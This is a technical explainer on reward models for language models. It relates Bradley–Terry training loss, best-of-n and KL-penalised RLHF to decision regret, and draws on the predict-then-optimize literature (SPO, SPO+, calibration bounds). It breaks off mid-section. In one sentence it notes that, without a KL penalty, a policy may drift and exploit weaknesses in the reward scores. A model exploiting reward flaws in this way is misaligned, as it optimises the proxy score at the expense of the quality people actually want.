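# Surrogate losses and decision regret in reward models trained for downstream objectives

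## Reward models, the decisions made from them, and regret

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. Developers of large language models use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model learns to produce responses that score highly.

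Training a reward model means minimising a loss, which measures how badly the model's scores fit the comparisons people made. The scores are then used to pick a response or to train a language model to produce higher-scoring ones, so what matters in the end is the quality of the resulting responses. A close fit to the comparisons is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good choice. Regret measures how much quality is lost through a bad choice.

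### From comparisons to scores

A language model that already follows instructions writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the best one. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes annotation screens with five-point or eight-point preference scales, but developers usually reduce the answer to a binary label before training. The label is relative, so even the chosen response may be wrong.

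Developers then take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and fit the model to the labels. For InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, OpenAI trained the reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts and used another 31,000 prompts to train the language model against the reward model.

The usual assumption about the labels is the Bradley–Terry model. It says that the probability of a person preferring response y₁ to response y₂ depends only on the difference between their true rewards:

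P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative log of the probability that the reward model r̂ assigns to the choice the person made:

loss = −log σ(r̂(x, chosen) − r̂(x, rejected)).

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, conclude that comparisons can identify only relative rewards. This limit does not affect the decisions below, which also stay the same when a constant is added to every score.

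By 2026, developers train on rewards from automatic checks, such as unit tests for code, as well as from human comparisons. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that these checks are also imperfect proxies, since unit tests are incomplete and checks on mathematical answers usually skip the intermediate steps.

### Three decision rules

The simplest way to use the scores is to pick the highest-scoring response from a fixed list. If the list is short, no other step is needed.

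Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt from a reference policy, usually the language model before RLHF, and returns the one with the highest reward model score. The language model does not change. A larger n provides more responses to choose from, but this helps only if the scores separate good responses from bad ones.

The third rule changes the language model. Here the language model is a policy π, a probability distribution over responses for each prompt, and training adjusts it to maximise

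E[r̂(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the reference policy and the average runs over prompts and over responses drawn from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one prompt it is the sum over responses of π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts probability on responses that π₀ rarely produces. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect: without it, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the scores.

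This problem has an exact solution, which Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, write out for the true reward. With the learned scores in its place it reads

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with its score. A small β lets the scores dominate and a large β keeps the policy near the reference. Best-of-n also has a limited reach in these terms. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, cite a bound of log n − 1 + 1/n on its KL divergence from the reference policy, about 1.8 for n = 16.

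Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons with the same logistic loss, using β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] as the score. The question of how fitting the comparisons leads to a good policy still applies.

All three rules are plug-in decisions, meaning that each does what would be best if the scores were true. For the third, this is an idealisation, because training moves the policy by gradient steps and may stop well short of the exact solution. Shang and colleagues show that the path the policy takes during training can matter. In their analysis, a wrongly low score for a mediocre response can make true reward rise faster by steering the policy away from a place where it would otherwise stall.

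### Excess risk and regret

A model's risk is its expected loss over the whole distribution of prompts and comparisons, as opposed to the average on its training sample. Even the true reward function has a positive Bradley–Terry risk, because people's choices are noisy, so the raw figure says little. Excess risk corrects for this:

excess risk of r̂ = risk of r̂ − lowest attainable risk.

Regret has the same shape but concerns decisions. Write V(d) for the value of a decision d under the downstream objective, which is the quantity that finally matters: true reward alone, say, or true reward minus a penalty. Then

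regret = V(best decision) − V(decision taken).

In this language the Bradley–Terry loss is a surrogate loss, one that developers minimise in place of the loss by which they judge the decisions. The same substitution is old in classification, where programs minimise a smooth logistic loss and users count mistakes. (Some writers, Liu and colleagues among them, also call the reward model itself a surrogate, for the true reward. That is a different substitution.)

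The definition of regret does not specify the objective, and authors choose different ones. Aminian and colleagues compare policies by expected true reward alone, while Han and colleagues include the KL penalty in the value. This choice can reverse the result of a comparison between policies.

### Three responses, two reward models

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 1.0, 0.8 and 0.0. Model P predicts 0.85, 0.90 and 0.00. Model Q predicts 2.0, 0.5 and 0.0.

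P has a much lower squared error than Q. Its errors of 0.15 on A and 0.10 on B give a total of 0.0225 + 0.0100 = 0.0325, while Q's errors of 1.0 and 0.3 give 1.09. But P ranks B above A, so choosing by P yields a true reward of 0.8 when 1.0 was available, a regret of 0.2. Q ranks A first, so choosing by Q yields zero regret.

The direction of the errors explains this. A leads B by only 0.2. P underestimates A and overestimates B by a combined 0.25, which is enough to reverse their order. Q's errors are larger, but both widen A's lead.

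The same problem arises with log loss as with squared error. If people compare the three pairs equally often and choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the lowest attainable risk is 0.630. P's risk is 0.634 and Q's is 0.724. A model that gave every response the same score would have a risk of 0.693, so Q fits the comparisons worse than that model even though it gives the best response the highest score.

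Best-of-n sampling shows a similar pattern. If the reference policy produces A, B and C with equal probability, a single draw has an expected true reward of 0.6. With Q, the expected true reward rises towards 1.0 as n grows. With P, it rises to 0.827 at n = 4 and then falls towards 0.8, because a larger sample is more likely to contain B, which P always scores above A.

With the same reference policy and β = 0.5, the exact KL-penalised solution for P puts probability 0.44 on A and 0.48 on B. The solution for Q puts 0.94 on A, whereas the best policy under the true rewards puts 0.55 there.

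| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.0325 | 1.09 |
| Excess Bradley–Terry risk | 0.004 | 0.094 |
| Regret when picking the top score | 0.2 | 0 |
| Regret of the KL-penalised policy, true reward only | 0.176 | 0.026 |
| Regret of the same policy, true reward minus penalty | 0.014 | 0.185 |

Q's policy earns more true reward, but it is much further from the reference policy than the true rewards would justify, so P does clearly better once the penalty is included. The ordering also depends on β. At β = 0.1 the penalty matters less, and the regrets in the last row become 0.071 for P and 0.013 for Q. Which model is better therefore depends on the decision rule and the objective.

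### The same problem in operations research

Operations researchers met this mismatch in problems such as routing, where a program predicts travel times and then computes the shortest route from its predictions. The name for this arrangement is predict-then-optimize. In the version that Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, set out, a decision maker sees features x and must choose a decision w from a known feasible set S so as to minimise the cost cᵀw. The cost vector c is unknown at that moment. A model predicts it as ĉ, and a solver returns w\*(ĉ), the best decision for the predicted costs. The authors' "SPO loss" is the true cost of that decision minus the lowest true cost available:

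cᵀw\*(ĉ) − min over w in S of cᵀw.

This is regret, with costs in place of rewards. The terms correspond as follows.

| Predict-then-optimize | Reward modelling |
|---|---|
| Features x | Prompt x |
| Cost vector c | Negative true rewards, one entry per response |
| Predicted costs ĉ | Negative scores from the reward model |
| Feasible set S | Available responses, or probability mixtures of them |
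| Decision w | The response chosen, or the policy |
| Solver w\*(ĉ) | The decision rule |
| SPO loss | Regret |

Under this mapping, the true cost vector in the example is (−1.0, −0.8, 0.0). P's choice has a cost of −0.8 and the lowest possible cost is −1.0, so the regret is again 0.2.

Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate the mismatch with two roads between two points, whose costs depend on a single feature. They fit one straight line per road to 20 data points. The least-squares lines follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the decision maker takes the wrong road for a range of feature values. Lines fitted to the SPO loss look nothing like the data but lead to no wrong decisions on it. Any pair of lines would do as well if they cross at a feature value between 0.8 and 0.9 and correctly predict which road has the lower cost on each side of the crossing.

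In their survey *Decision-Focused Learning*, Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) use a knapsack problem, in which the task is to choose the most valuable items that fit, to show why lower prediction error does not always lead to a better decision. Overestimating the value of an item that already belongs in the knapsack increases the prediction error without changing the selection, whereas a small error on an item near the margin can change it.

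The mapping is imperfect. The operations-research setting supplies complete past cost vectors, which is like having annotators write down the true reward of every response, but reward modelling has only noisy comparisons. A trained policy can also move towards responses unlike any that people compared, whereas a road network stays fixed. Theorists use coverage coefficients to measure this gap between the policy's responses and the compared ones.

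Scale is another difference. Multiplying every predicted cost by ten doesn't change the shortest route, and Elmachtoub and Grigas note that such scaling doesn't change the SPO loss either. It also doesn't change which response has the top score. It does change a KL-penalised policy, because doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β, and this explains much of what went wrong with Q. Mandi and colleagues define regret for any objective, not only a linear one, so their definition covers the KL-penalised case.

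### Guarantees, training losses and changed objectives

Perfect predictions always lead to the best decision, so zero error means zero regret. Real reward models always have some error, so the practical question is what a low but positive training loss guarantees. *A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates* (2019) frames this question in a way that also applies to reward models, as how far the excess surrogate risk must fall before the excess risk that matters is below a chosen level ε. In the example, an excess risk of 0.004 was too high to guarantee the right choice between A and B.

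Two-stage learning fits the predictor for accuracy and optimises afterwards, while decision-focused learning trains the predictor to lower regret directly. Regret is hard to train on because it jumps when the decision changes and is flat everywhere else, so Elmachtoub and Grigas train on a convex upper bound, SPO+. Liu (2026) argues in the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* that the same idea should guide which data people collect, since observations near the point where the decision changes are more useful than those where it is already clear. Han and colleagues do something similar for language models. They generate many responses, choose which pairs to send to annotators, and judge that choice by the value of the final policy.

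A reward model with a perfect record under one objective can do worse than another model when the objective changes after training. Suppose an operator decides that A is too long and applies a penalty of 0.3 to it. The true values become 0.7, 0.8 and 0.0, so B is now the best response. The operator subtracts the same penalty from each model's score for A, without retraining either model. P then chooses B and has no regret, while Q, which had the perfect record under the old objective, still chooses A and has a regret of 0.1.

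## How a surrogate loss controls regret

If every score is close to the true reward, the regret from acting on the scores is small, whatever the direction of the errors. For a single prompt, the proof takes two lines of algebra. Bounding regret from a training loss is harder, because the loss is an average over many prompts with noisy labels. Such a bound depends on the loss function, the noise and the set of available decisions.

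### The plug-in bound

Take one prompt and a list of responses. Let a\* be the response with the highest true reward and â the response with the highest score, and let e be the largest absolute error |r̂(a) − r(a)| on the list. Then

regret = r(a\*) − r(â) = [r(a\*) − r̂(a\*)] + [r̂(a\*) − r̂(â)] + [r̂(â) − r(â)]

≤ e + 0 + e = 2e.

The middle bracket is at most zero because â has the highest score, and each of the other two is at most e.

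In the earlier example, responses A, B and C had true rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.0, and model P scored them 0.85, 0.90 and 0.00. P's largest error is 0.15, so its regret is at most 0.3. Its actual regret is 0.2. The bound is higher because it allows 0.15, 0 and 0.15 for the three brackets, which are actually 0.15, −0.05 and 0.10. Model Q, with scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.0, has zero regret but a largest error of 1.0. Its bound of 2.0 is useless because the worst choice on this prompt has a regret of only 1.0.

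The factor of two cannot be improved in general. Suppose two responses have true rewards of 0.29 and 0, and the model scores them 0.14 and 0.15. Both errors are 0.15. The model picks the wrong response, and the regret is 0.29, just under twice the error.

The bound can be slightly tighter for reward models. Adding a constant to all the scores changes no decision, so we can choose the constant that minimizes the largest absolute error. That error is then half the range of the errors, and regret is at most the full range. P's errors run from −0.15 to 0.10, which gives a bound of 0.25. Q's run from −0.3 to 1.0, which gives 1.3.

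For best-of-n sampling, the list is the n responses drawn, and the bound limits the loss relative to the best of them. Drawing more responses can only raise e, because the model might be badly wrong on one of the new ones.

The bound also holds for the KL-penalised policy when the downstream objective includes the penalty. The penalty is the same either way, so replacing r with r̂ changes the value of any policy by at most e, and the three-bracket argument works for policies as it does for responses. If training stops at a policy whose penalised score is η below the maximum, the middle bracket can be as large as η and the bound becomes 2e + η. The bound's weakness is that, for a language model, e is the largest error over every response that a policy could produce, including text unlike anything in the training data.

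### A bound for any set of decisions

Liu proves a general version for a decision w from a bounded set S with cost cᵀw. As before, w\*(ĉ) is the best decision for the predicted costs. The regret splits into two terms:

cᵀ(w\*(ĉ) − w\*(c)) = (c − ĉ)ᵀ(w\*(ĉ) − w\*(c)) + ĉᵀ(w\*(ĉ) − w\*(c)).

The last term is at most zero, because w\*(ĉ) is the cheapest decision under the predicted costs. The other term is at most the length of the error multiplied by the distance between the two decisions. Therefore

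regret ≤ ‖ĉ − c‖ × ‖w\*(ĉ) − w\*(c)‖ ≤ D ‖ĉ − c‖,

where D is the diameter of S, the greatest distance between any two feasible decisions.

The result holds for Euclidean length and for other pairs of a norm and its dual. For example, we can measure the distance between decisions by the sum of absolute differences and the error by its largest absolute entry. A choice among listed responses is a vector with a 1 for the chosen response and 0 elsewhere, so two different choices are 2 apart by this measure, and the formula reduces to the plug-in bound. With Euclidean length, the diameter is √2 and P's error has length √0.0325, or about 0.180, so the bound is about 0.255.

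The diameter grows with the number of parts in a decision. Two 20-road routes that share no roads differ in 40 entries. An error of one minute per road could then add up to 40 minutes of regret if every error made the slower route look better by comparison.

### Calibration functions

Developers do not know the error on each prompt and can at best estimate an average loss. The rewards in their data are also noisy, since two raters may rate the same response differently. Let r(a) now be the mean reward of response a. The noise adds the same amount to every model's expected squared error, so a model's excess squared risk is the average squared distance between its scores and the mean rewards.

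A calibration function δ relates excess surrogate risk to regret. For a given prompt and surrogate loss, δ(ε) is the infimum of the excess surrogate risk over all predictions whose regret is at least ε. Any prediction with excess surrogate risk below δ(ε) therefore has regret below ε. The surrogate is calibrated if δ(ε) > 0 for every ε > 0.

On the prompt with A, B and C, the possible regrets are 0, 0.2 and 1.0. The smallest squared error that brings B level with A is 0.02, which comes from lowering A's score by 0.1 and raising B's by 0.1. The smallest that brings C level with the others is 0.56, with all three scores at 0.6. So δ(ε) is 0.02 for ε up to 0.2, and 0.56 for ε above 0.2 and up to 1.0. P's squared error is 0.0325. A model with that error might choose B over A, as P does, but it cannot choose C. Q's squared error of 1.09 is above both thresholds, so a model with that error could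 choose any of the three.

A useful guarantee needs one function for all prompts and noise distributions. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınc-Karzan (2020), in *Risk Guarantees for End-to-End Prediction and Optimization Processes*, prove that for squared loss

δ(ε) ≥ ε²/D²,

with D the Euclidean diameter. This follows from the geometry of the general bound: a regret of ε requires an error of length at least ε/D, and squaring gives the result. For a list of responses D² is 2, and the formula gives 0.02 at ε = 0.2, which is exactly the threshold for A and B.

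The step from one prompt to many uses Jensen's inequality, by which a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Applied to ε²/D², it gives

average regret ≤ D × √(excess squared risk).

If a calibration function is not convex, the same argument works with the largest convex function that lies below it.

Because the bound depends on the square root of the excess squared risk, a developer must cut that risk to a quarter to halve the bound. The bound is loosest when errors are concentrated on a few prompts. Suppose the excess squared risk is 0.005 and D is √2, so the bound on average regret is 0.1. If the error is the same on every prompt, regret could be as high as 0.1 on each. If all the error falls on 1% of prompts, each of those has a squared error of 0.5 and a regret of at most 1.0, so the average regret is at most 0.01.

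Ho-Nguyen and Kılınc-Karzan find it counter-intuitive that squared loss should give any guarantee of this kind, because the loss contains no information about the decision problem. Squared error is a sum over the entries of the cost vector, so a developer could train a separate predictor for each entry and still have a bound on regret, even though a small change in one entry can change the decision. Because the guarantee is this general, the bound must allow for errors in the direction that causes the most regret.

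Their theorem also allows a known convex term in the objective, so that the decision maker minimises f(w) + cᵀw. A KL penalty with a fixed β and a fixed reference policy is such a term. The square-root bound therefore covers the KL-penalised policy, but a direct calculation does better unless β is small. Write π̂ for the policy that is best under the scores and π\* for the policy that is best under the true rewards. From the exact solution for each, the regret works out as β KL(π̂ ‖ π\*). Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for averages of exponentials, then gives

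regret ≤ (range of the errors)²/(8β).

At β = 0.5, this bound is 0.016 for P, whose actual regret is 0.014. At β = 0.1, the bound is 0.078 and the regret is 0.071. Regret here falls with the square of the error because a small error changes the policy only slightly, whereas a choice from a list changes either completely or not at all. As β approaches zero, this bound grows without limit, so the plug-in bound becomes tighter.

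Absolute error lacks squared loss's guarantee because it is lowest at the median, while the best decision depends on the mean. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınc-Karzan show that it is still Fisher consistent when the noise is symmetric about a central point, where the mean and median agree. Fisher consistency means that every prediction that exactly minimises the expected surrogate loss also minimises the expected regret. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınc-Karzan also prove that, for convex losses that meet mild technical conditions, Fisher consistency is equivalent to calibration. This makes calibration much easier to check, because one only has to examine the exact minimisers. But the equivalence holds for one noise distribution at a time and gives no rate.

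### Why regret is hard to train on

Model P shows the jumps and flat stretches that make regret hard to minimise directly. If its scores for B and C stay fixed while its score for A rises from 0.85, regret stays at 0.2 until A's score reaches 0.90, then drops to zero. The slope is zero everywhere except at that jump, so gradient descent, which uses the slope to adjust a model in the direction that lowers the loss, leaves the scores unchanged.

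The same picture holds for any number of responses. The scores for one prompt can be treated as the coordinates of a point. The space of these points divides into regions, one for each response that could have the top score, and every point in a region leads to the same decision. Liu describes these regions as cones, meaning that a ray from the origin that starts in one stays in it, so multiplying all the scores by a positive number leaves the regret unchanged.

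The distance from a point to the nearest boundary is the gap between the top two scores, divided by √2. For the true rewards in the example, it is 0.2/√2, or 0.141. The error vector of any model that scores B above A must be at least that long, and P's has a length of 0.180. Liu also proves that scaling up an error without changing its direction never lowers regret. There is therefore a critical size below which P's errors would leave A as its choice, and P would reach it if all its errors were a little more than a fifth smaller.

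Liu shows that expected regret is still flat around almost every prediction, even after averaging over noisy outcomes, because the prediction affects it only through the decision. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that counting mistakes in two-class classification is a special case of their SPO ("Smart Predict, then Optimize") loss. Minimising the SPO loss over a training set is therefore also computationally difficult, since it is at least as hard as minimising the number of classification mistakes, which can be NP-hard.

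With noisy data, the SPO loss differs from regret in that it compares each decision with the best one in hindsight. Suppose response A is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability and response B is always worth 0.4. Choosing A earns 0.5 on average, the most possible without knowing the outcome. A chooser with hindsight would average 0.7, so the expected SPO loss is 0.2 for choosing A and 0.3 for choosing B. The difference of 0.1 is the excess SPO risk of choosing B, and it equals the regret of choosing B at the mean rewards. Liu proves that excess SPO risk and regret at the mean are always equal.

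The definition of regret must also specify how to break ties. A model that predicts zero for everything rates all decisions equally, so it would have zero regret if ties were broken in favor of the truly best decision. Elmachtoub and Grigas prevent this by assuming that the decision maker takes the worst of the tied decisions.

### The SPO+ loss

In terms of rewards, Elmachtoub and Grigas start their derivation of the convex upper bound SPO+ from the regret r(a\*) − r(â). For any number k ≥ 0,

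−r(â) = [k r̂(â) − r(â)] − k r̂(â) ≤ max over a of {k r̂(a) − r(a)} − k r̂(â).

This holds because the maximum over all responses is at least the value at â. With the best k for each prompt, nothing is lost: Elmachtoub and Grigas use duality theory to show that the bound then equals the SPO loss. They fix k = 2 for every prompt, which may loosen the bound. They justify this by noting that a common multiplier mainly sets the scale of the predictions. The expression is still not convex, because it subtracts the top score r̂(â). In the last step they replace that score with r̂(a\*), which is never larger. The result is

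SPO+ = max over a of {2r̂(a) − r(a)} − {2r̂(a\*) − r(a\*)}.

For P, the values of 2r̂(a) − r(a) are 0.7 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.0 for C. The SPO+ loss is the maximum, 1.0, minus the value for the best response, A, which gives 0.3. This exceeds the regret of 0.2 by 0.1. Fixing k = 2 adds nothing to the loss in this case, so the excess comes entirely from the last step. For Q, the values are 3.0, 0.2 and 0.0, and the loss is zero because A has the maximum.

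Rearranging the formula shows what SPO+ rewards:

SPO+ = max over a of {[r(a\*) − r(a)] − 2[r̂(a\*) − r̂(a)]}.

The SPO+ loss is zero when the best response's predicted lead over every other response is at least half its true lead. A truly leads B by 0.2, so A's predicted score must exceed B's by at least 0.1. If P's score for A rose to 0.95, P would choose correctly but would still have an SPO+ loss of 0.1. Overestimating a lead adds no loss, which is why Q does so well.

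SPO+ is therefore sensitive to scale, unlike regret. A model that returned one tenth of each true reward would make perfect choices from the list, but its SPO+ loss would be 0.8, because it would predict that A leads C by only 0.1, which is less than half the true lead of 1.

SPO+ also has a slope that training can use. For P, a small training step raises the score of A and lowers the score of B by the same amount. In general, the step raises the score of the best response and lowers the score of the response that attains the maximum in the formula. Each step requires solving one more decision problem, with 2r̂ − r in place of the rewards. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that when the decision is a two-class label, SPO+ becomes the hinge loss, the convex loss used in support vector machines.

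The formula uses a reward for every listed response, so a developer who has only comparisons cannot compute it.

### When SPO+ leads to the right decision

Minimising an upper bound on regret need not minimise regret. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimising the SPO+ loss does, provided there is more than one decision to choose from and the distribution of costs meets three conditions. It must have a positive density everywhere, it must be symmetric about its mean, and the mean costs must have a unique best decision. Under these conditions, the vector of mean costs is the only minimiser of the expected SPO+ loss, and it also minimises expected squared loss. Normally distributed noise satisfies the first two conditions.

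Requiring a positive density everywhere excludes rewards that take only a few values, such as pass-or-fail tests and star ratings. Symmetric noise alone does not give consistency, as one of Elmachtoub and Grigas's counterexamples shows. Restated in rewards, it has three options. The first is always worth 0. The other two are worth either 2 and −1 or 0 and 1, with equal probability, so their mean rewards are 1 and 0. Scores equal to the mean rewards give the minimum expected SPO+ loss, which is 2. Scores of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 give the same expected loss, but they rank the third option first even though the second has the highest mean reward.

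The symmetry condition excludes a more worrying case for reward models, in which one response is usually a little better than the other but occasionally much worse. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınc-Karzan show that, with two options, minimising the expected SPO+ loss selects the one favoured by the median difference in reward, although regret depends on the mean difference. Suppose A beats B by 1 with probability 0.6 and loses by 3 with probability 0.4. A is worse by 0.6 on average, but the expected SPO+ loss is lowest when the model predicts a lead of 0.5 for A. A model trained on unlimited data would therefore choose A and have a regret of 0.6. With squared loss, it would predict the mean difference of −0.6 and choose B.

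They also find that SPO+ fails when each observation names one correct response, worth 1, and every other response is worth 0. If each response is correct less than half the time, say with probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the expected SPO+ loss is lowest when all the scores are equal. Equal scores give the model no basis for a choice, although one response is more likely to be correct than the others. SPO+ performed poorly for this reason in their simulations of multiclass classification. They conclude that consistency matters at least as much as whether a loss takes the decision problem into account.

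Requiring a unique best decision excludes exact ties. This is the mildest of the conditions, because choosing between two responses with the same mean reward does not affect expected regret.

### How quickly regret falls under SPO+

Consistency describes the exact minimiser of an expected loss, which cannot be determined from a finite sample. Liu and Grigas (2021) therefore derive calibration functions for SPO+ in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*.

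They first show that continuous, symmetric noise is not enough for a uniform bound on regret. Their example is a distribution with two narrow peaks on opposite sides of the mean, roughly the pattern for a response that raters either love or hate. As the peaks narrow, the excess SPO+ risk of a prediction with fixed regret ε shrinks towards zero, so no positive δ(ε) can hold for all such distributions, even though SPO+ is consistent for each of them.

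To exclude these cases when the feasible set is a polyhedron, Liu and Grigas require the density of the costs to be at least a fixed fraction of a normal density with the same mean. A polyhedron is a set with flat faces and corners, such as the probability mixtures of a list of responses. The normal density's standard deviation must stay below a fixed limit M, and it must not be too small compared with the size of the mean. This rules out noise concentrated around a few values and also, less naturally, costs that are almost free of noise. An extension covers densities that meet the condition only on a bounded region, so rewards may have a ceiling and a floor. The result is

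δ(ε) ≥ constant × min{ε²/(DM), ε}.

For small ε this is of order ε², the same order as for squared loss.

The constant in this bound shrinks rapidly as the number of responses grows. One of its factors is (1 + 2√3 D/d)^(1−m), where m is the number of entries in the cost vector, D is the diameter of the feasible set, and d is the set's width in its narrowest direction. Because probabilities sum to one, the set of probability mixtures has zero width, so one must first drop an entry by measuring every reward relative to one of the responses. The factor is then about 0.13 for three responses and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for ten. With a constant that small, the bound still establishes how regret scales with excess risk, but a developer cannot use it to choose a target training loss. The corresponding constant for squared loss is 1/2 for any number of responses.

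Liu and Grigas obtain a better rate when the feasible set S has a curved boundary. They assume that S is a level set of a smooth, strongly convex function, which is the set of points where a bowl-shaped function stays below some limit, such as a ball. On a polyhedron, a tiny change in the costs can make the best decision jump from one corner to another. On a curved set, a small change in the direction of the costs moves the best decision only slightly along the boundary, and the regret is on the order of the square of that movement. The calibration function is then at least a constant times ε, so regret is at most a constant times the excess SPO+ risk.

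The curvature assumption excludes picking the top response from a list, because that decision always changes in jumps. The theorem also requires the noise distribution to be rotationally symmetric, meaning its density depends only on a suitable distance from the mean, and its spread to be limited relative to the size of the mean. Skewed noise fails this condition too.

An extension of the theorem covers probability mixtures whose entropy must stay above a minimum. This is close to the way developers constrain language models, because a minimum on a policy's entropy is the same as a maximum on its KL divergence from a uniform reference policy. But this is a fixed limit, not a penalty, so doubling the scores leaves the best policy unchanged. Liu and Grigas also use curvature in training. For a ten-class classification problem, they computed SPO+ as if the set of mixtures had slightly rounded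 edges, and they present the results as illustrating the faster convergence that curved sets allow.

With n independent samples and a model class that is not too complex, the excess SPO+ risk falls in proportion to n^(−1/2). For a polyhedron, δ(ε) is of order ε², so the guaranteed regret falls as the square root of the excess risk, or n^(−1/4). For a curved set, δ(ε) is of order ε, so the guaranteed regret falls as n^(−1/2). Halving it therefore takes sixteen times as much data for a polyhedron and four times as much for a curved set. Liu and Grigas leave open whether the rate for polyhedra can be improved, and they note that squared loss already has a guarantee of n^(−1/2) for polyhedra.

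Both rates assume that the model class is well specified, meaning that some model in it predicts the mean cost exactly for every x. This excludes straight lines fitted to curved data, as in the example of the two roads. In a misspecified class, the lowest SPO+ risk may be well above the lowest that any function can attain. More data does not close that gap, so the regret bound obtained from the calibration function does not shrink to zero.

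The rates also assume independent samples. Liu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method with Dependent Data*, extend them to time series with normally distributed costs, if the series is stationary and observations far apart in time are nearly independent. They cut the series into blocks and treat alternate blocks as if they were independent samples. The exponents remain 1/4 and 1/2, but m, the number of blocks used, replaces n. A series of 10,000 observations in blocks of 50 gives m = 100, so the term n^(−1/4) = 0.10 becomes m^(−1/4) = 0.32. The stationarity condition excludes data whose distribution drifts, such as ratings collected in batches, each on responses from a newer policy.

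## When training for the decision helps and when it hurts

When a model class is misspecified, every model in it makes errors somewhere, and the training loss determines where. Decision-focused learning puts the errors where they harm decisions least. When the class is well specified, there is no such trade-off, and a loss that depends only on decisions uses the data less efficiently, so two-stage learning usually reaches low regret with less data.

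### A straight line through curved data

Liu's tutorial simplifies Elmachtoub and Grigas's two-road problem. A driver chooses between a route that always costs 1 and a route whose cost depends on a feature x, such as the weather, which ranges from 0 to 8. The best rule switches routes at about x = 1. Liu draws one line that predicts the second route's cost and puts the switch in the right place. A least-squares line fits the observed costs much better, but it puts the switch at x = 4, so the driver takes the wrong route whenever x is between 1 and 4.

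As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose x is uniform and the variable route costs 4.5 when x is below 1 and 0.5 otherwise, so its average cost is 1. A least-squares line always passes through the average of the data, which here is x = 4 and a cost of 1. The line slopes downwards, so it predicts a cost above 1 for every x below 4, and the driver takes the fixed route for those trips. When x is between 1 and 4, that choice wastes 0.5 per trip. This happens on three-eighths of all trips, so the average regret is 0.19.

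A line has zero regret if it switches routes at x = 1, but the best-fitting line that does so explains 12% of the variance in cost, compared with 33% for the least-squares line. More data would not help two-stage learning, because the least-squares line would converge to the same wrong crossing point. If the model allowed a step at x = 1, the most accurate fit would also make the best decisions.

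The least-squares line goes wrong because it responds to costs that don't affect the choice. If the variable route cost 2 instead of 4.5 when x is below 1, the best decisions would be the same, but the line would cross at about x = 1.5 instead of 4.

### When the model class is right

*Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) gives an example in which two-stage learning does better than training for the decision. The feature x is uniform between −1 and 1, and the decision z can be any number in the same range. The cost is Y times z, where Y equals x plus normal noise with variance σ². So the true function is f\*(x) = x, and the best decision is z = 1 when x is negative and z = −1 when x is positive.

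The model class consists of the functions x − θ, which include the true one at θ = 0. A model with a positive θ chooses wrongly when x is between 0 and θ, and each wrong choice costs 2x more than the right one. Since x has density ½,

regret = ∫ from 0 to θ of 2x · ½ dx = θ²/2,

and the same formula holds for negative θ.

Two-stage learning fits θ by least squares, which in this class gives the average of x minus the average of Y. The estimate has mean 0 and variance σ²/n, so the expected regret is σ²/(2n). With σ² = 1 and 100 observations, that is 0.005.

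Direct regret minimisation instead picks the θ whose decisions would have performed best on the training data. Its regret is harder to calculate, so Hu and colleagues simulated both methods 500 times at each of several sample sizes from 32 to 2,048. On a plot of log regret against log sample size, the fitted slope is −1.02 for two-stage learning and −0.669 for direct minimisation. Halving the regret therefore takes about twice as much data with two-stage learning and nearly three times as much with direct minimisation.

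A rough calculation explains the slope of about −2/3. Moving θ from 0 to a small positive value t changes the decision on about nt/2 observations. The true total regret from those changes is of order nt², while the noise adds a random amount of order √(nt). The noise can hide the regret until the two are of similar size, which happens when t is of order n^(−1/3). Regret per decision is t²/2, so it falls as n^(−2/3).

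Direct minimisation discards information that two-stage learning uses, and this is clearest when Y has no noise. A single observation then determines θ, so two-stage learning has no regret. Direct minimisation can establish only that the cost changes sign somewhere between two neighbouring observations, because every θ in that gap leads to the same decisions on the training data. The gap has a width of order 1/n, which leaves a regret of order 1/n².

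The same thing happens to observations far from the threshold when the data are noisy. For least squares, an observation at x = 0.9 is as informative about θ as one at x = 0, because the model class fixes the slope of the line. For direct minimisation, it is informative only about whether θ lies above or below 0.9. Two-stage learning is faster because it relies on the shape of the model, but this reliance can also hurt the decision, as in the two-route example, where assuming a straight line let costs far from the threshold move the crossing point.

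### Near-ties and the speed of learning

Hu and colleagues first prove general bounds for well-specified classes when the feasible set is a polytope (a bounded polyhedron). Regret falls at least as fast as n^(−1/2) for both methods, up to logarithmic factors. These bounds alone don't show that either method is better.

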